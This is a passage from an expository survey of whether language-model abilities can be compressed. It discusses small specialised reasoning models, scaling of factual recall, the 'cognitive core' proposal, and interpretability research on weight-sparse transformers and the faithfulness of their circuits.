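where c covers a short program and the seed for the random matrices. The 208 bits are useless without the original model, whose file takes up 122 billion bits, and even U, Σ and V have to come from it. In the same way, "page 94" is a short description of a page only for someone who has the book. The fact that larger models need smaller updates makes the point clearer, since a longer book doesn't make its pages simpler.

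### Small models and large ones

Training a small model to do one thing well avoids some of these problems, because the size of its file is an upper limit on the storage that ability requires. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a 3-billion-parameter coding model and trained it further on mathematics, programming and science, first on solutions from stronger models and then with reinforcement learning.

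| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

The small model also made four attempts at each of 32 programming problems from contests held in April and May 2026, and 123 of the 128 attempts were correct. The problems are so recent that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into a compact core, while broad knowledge needs many parameters because it covers so many separate facts.

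For competition mathematics, the first half of this is well supported. A model that takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter matched models more than a hundred times its size. But the larger models also have to do many other things, so their size doesn't measure what mathematics alone requires. The small model's training concentrated on these tasks, which could explain part of its weakness in science.

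*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 questions about facts in seven grades of obscurity, such as the year a museum opened or the field of a little-known researcher. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, whereas on GPQA-Diamond, models of a given size improved by about two percentage points a month.

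One would expect this if better training can shorten a method but not a list of unrelated facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) similarly predicts that storing more independent facts in a fixed amount of memory makes a model less accurate on each. However, Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so some of the link with size comes from how the questions were selected. Models that often decline to answer also score lower than their knowledge would allow.

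Li treats GPQA-Diamond as a test of reasoning because scores rise without extra parameters, while Xu and colleagues treat it as a test of knowledge because their small model does badly on it. The questions presumably require both knowledge and reasoning. Most real tasks do too, which makes it hard to find out how many bits either ability needs by itself.

### The cognitive core

If reasoning takes up little space and facts take up a lot, engineers could leave out most of the facts. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post, proposed a "pure-reasoner" model that relies on outside tools for the rest. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the idea as the "cognitive core" a few weeks later, in June 2025 according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025). *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of a model with a few billion parameters that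 "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

The blogger Goedecke argues that a model small enough to run all day on a phone could sort messages and research topics at almost no cost. When it needs background, adding a short summary from a search would be cheaper by orders of magnitude than running a model large enough to hold the facts in its weights. The pruning experiments support this, since damaged models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

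The main objection, which Goedecke also raises, is that reasoning may itself need a lot of background knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will not think to look it up. The open-book tests do not test this, because the researchers had already found the right passage. Competition mathematics hardly tests it either, because the problems state all their specifics and draw on a small set of well-known theorems.

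Reasoning can also help models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched on, models gave correct answers to factual questions that they did not produce without it, even over many attempts. Less capable models benefited more. Li found a smaller effect, an average gain of 2.3 percentage points over 30 pairs of models, and none for the most obscure facts. Reasoning apparently helps a model retrieve facts stored in its weights but can't supply missing ones. This complicates the closed-book results, because a compressed model may fail to retrieve a fact that its weights still contain.

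Some researchers think that current training ties reasoning to knowledge more than necessary. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* reports that models transferred their skills poorly to unusual programming languages in tests, and suggests that their reasoning is tied to their training text. It proposes training models by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks before they learn from natural text.

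In *building a cognitive core 1*, Saponati ran a more modest experiment, training models with 0.8 billion parameters on a collection of mathematical texts. Adding artificial variants of the texts improved the models' reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems, and models trained with the variants matched the original model's final performance after much less training. But mathematical texts also teach mathematical facts, so the experiment can't show how little knowledge a model needs to reason well.

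## A language model trained to use few connections

Pruning a trained language model removes weights, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead kept nearly all of a model's weights at zero while training it to predict Python code, so that each neuron had only a few connections. If such a model predicts code as well as an ordinary one and people can understand how it works, then the code can't be what makes the ordinary model hard to understand.

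A common explanation for the tangle is "superposition". A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Spreading a concept out requires many connections, and a sparse model has few of them.

### Holding weights at zero

After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each table, measured by magnitude, to zero. If a row contains 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and can keep only two weights, the last two become zero, although a large enough update can make them nonzero again later. Training started with every weight in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero fell steadily over the first half. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

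GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models generated the Python code. Ten billion tokens were especially simple, repetitive code, and another 25 billion were closer to the full range of Python. The data are therefore not strictly human-written, although the GPT models had learned from human code.

### Finding the parts that do a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task they looked for the smallest "circuit", a set of neurons and other small components that can do the task without the rest of the model. They froze all components outside the circuit at their average activity over the training data, so that those components carried no information about the current input.

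There are too many possible sets of components to try them all, so Gao and colleagues gave each component an on/off switch and trained the switches with penalties for wrong answers and for each component left on. They then kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues checked the circuits in two ways. Each circuit still did its task when they froze every other component at its average value, and the full model did the task badly when they froze only the circuit. A stricter test would replace the other components' values with values from random inputs instead of averages. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass tests of this kind.

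### Closing a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for choosing the closing mark works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Where the text should end, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and ignore everything in between.
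3. The head copies the second neuron's output from the opening mark to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. Its four main parts have a total of 41 connections to the model, few enough for a person to look at them all.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the model answers correctly. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model should close the nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, which did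 fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too. They may use the same averaging method, although a different method could have the same weakness.

### The same loss with smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted Python equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. As with the two skull networks, the difference can't be due to the data.

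The factor of 16 may exaggerate how much simpler the sparse model's computation is, because the search counts individual components. The network that adds modulo 113 uses only five frequencies but spreads them over hundreds of neurons, so this kind of count would make a simple method look large. An ordinary language model may similarly contain simple steps that don't correspond to individual neurons.

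Another experiment suggests that the two kinds of model have something in common. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal activity and that of an ordinary model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

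### What readability costs

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, because there are more possible places for the connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The gap exists partly because chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

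Natural data alone don't force a model to be tangled, though they might when computing power is limited. An ordinary model predicts better than one trained to use few connections, given the same amount of computation, perhaps partly because it uses the same neurons for several purposes.

### Longer and easier to read

A sparse model can also take more bits to store than the values of its nonzero weights, because the file has to record their positions too. If a million weights out of a billion are nonzero, their values take 16 million bits at 16 bits each, and their positions take about 11 million more. Increasing the total number of weights made the circuits smaller, but doubling it with the same number nonzero adds roughly another million bits to the file. The larger model also predicts better, so some of the extra bits may hold extra knowledge.

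One part of the models is clearly both long and readable. Gao and colleagues added a full table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. With 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, or 67 million bits at 16 bits each. Anyone can look up an entry and see what it does, as with the table of 1,000 names. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to store the information about these token pairs.

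Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared sparse and ordinary models at equal loss. They limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, and trained on short children's stories. An ordinary model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. To measure readability, they had a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the smaller ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 67%, so having more neurons was not enough to match the sparse model's readability.

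By contrast, the student-and-teacher code for language models is short, but a reader can learn nothing from it about how the model works. Sparse training therefore addresses one of the three senses of "incompressible", the lack of a readable explanation, and it may do so by making the stored model longer.

### When a circuit misrepresents the model

A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple stories, using two-layer models with 0.5 to 1.4 million nonzero weights. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the ordinary one, but the advantage was smaller for choosing between a full stop and a question mark, and one of the three sparse models had no advantage on that task.

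Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the word after a phrase about a man should be "is" and the word after a phrase about a woman should be "when". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 components that got more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 components for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The nonsense rule would not have helped the model predict its training text, so pruning presumably created the behaviour by removing some parts and keeping others.

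Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun should match the first name. When the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model can't have relied on this second rule, because it was right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and got nearly all of those sentences wrong.

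Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also froze unused components at zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. When unused components were frozen at their averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took around 100 components. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection than most, because it correctly predicted how the complete model would fail.

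### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than pruned circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python test describing those places. The test counted as an explanation if restoring the weight only where the test was true recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The test also had to work on new text.

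| Model | Text | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python | 15% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | Mixed text | 0.4% |

Sparse training made a large difference, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable explanation. Some may have gone unexplained only because the tests were unsuitable. For a weight in the quotation-mark circuit, tests that used only the current token failed completely, because the token alone doesn't show whether a mark opens or closes a string. A test that could also use the previous eight tokens succeeded. Even a successful test shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

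The explanations are much longer than what they explain. Half of the Python model's explanations have more than 186 characters, or about 1,500 bits, while a weight and its position take up fewer than 30 bits.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Weight-sparse training has not scaled to large models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit also described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

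Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced the number of attention links between tokens instead of the number of weights. They trained finished models to use fewer links without letting the loss rise much. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection of text kept 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks and two models, the circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer links than in the original models.

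The model's size and the kind of text stayed the same and the loss barely changed, so neither the text nor a shortage of neurons required most of those links. The model had them because ordinary training doesn't penalize them. But Draye and colleagues left the neurons' own connections dense, and those carry out much of a model's computation.

### Whether ordinary models are tangled

Some researchers now doubt that ordinary networks need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that changing an image network's design, while keeping its size and training data the same, made nearly every neuron in the last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons' positive or negative responses have one main function and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.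 Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one function.

These figures may differ from the low scores for ordinary models in the sparse-training experiments because those models were far smaller and the experiments used different tests. A neuron can also have a clear function even if most of its incoming weights don't. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one possible reason why weights lack a clear function. When a model passes many features through a limited number of channels, two unrelated features can end up with a strong connection that is useless or even harmful. If researchers could identify and remove such connections, they might recover a sparse model from an ordinary one without sparse training.

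### Rules and everything else

Gao and colleagues chose tasks that favour short explanations. The rule for matching quotation marks, for example, fits in a sentence. They studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Each still took about a day's work, and they only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

None of the 20 tasks tests the kind of knowledge that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, such as who tends to carry balloons. A sparse model would still have to store such facts, and nobody has shown that it stores them as separate entries that a person could read. More training data tended to make the circuits larger, even as the model's predictions improved. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
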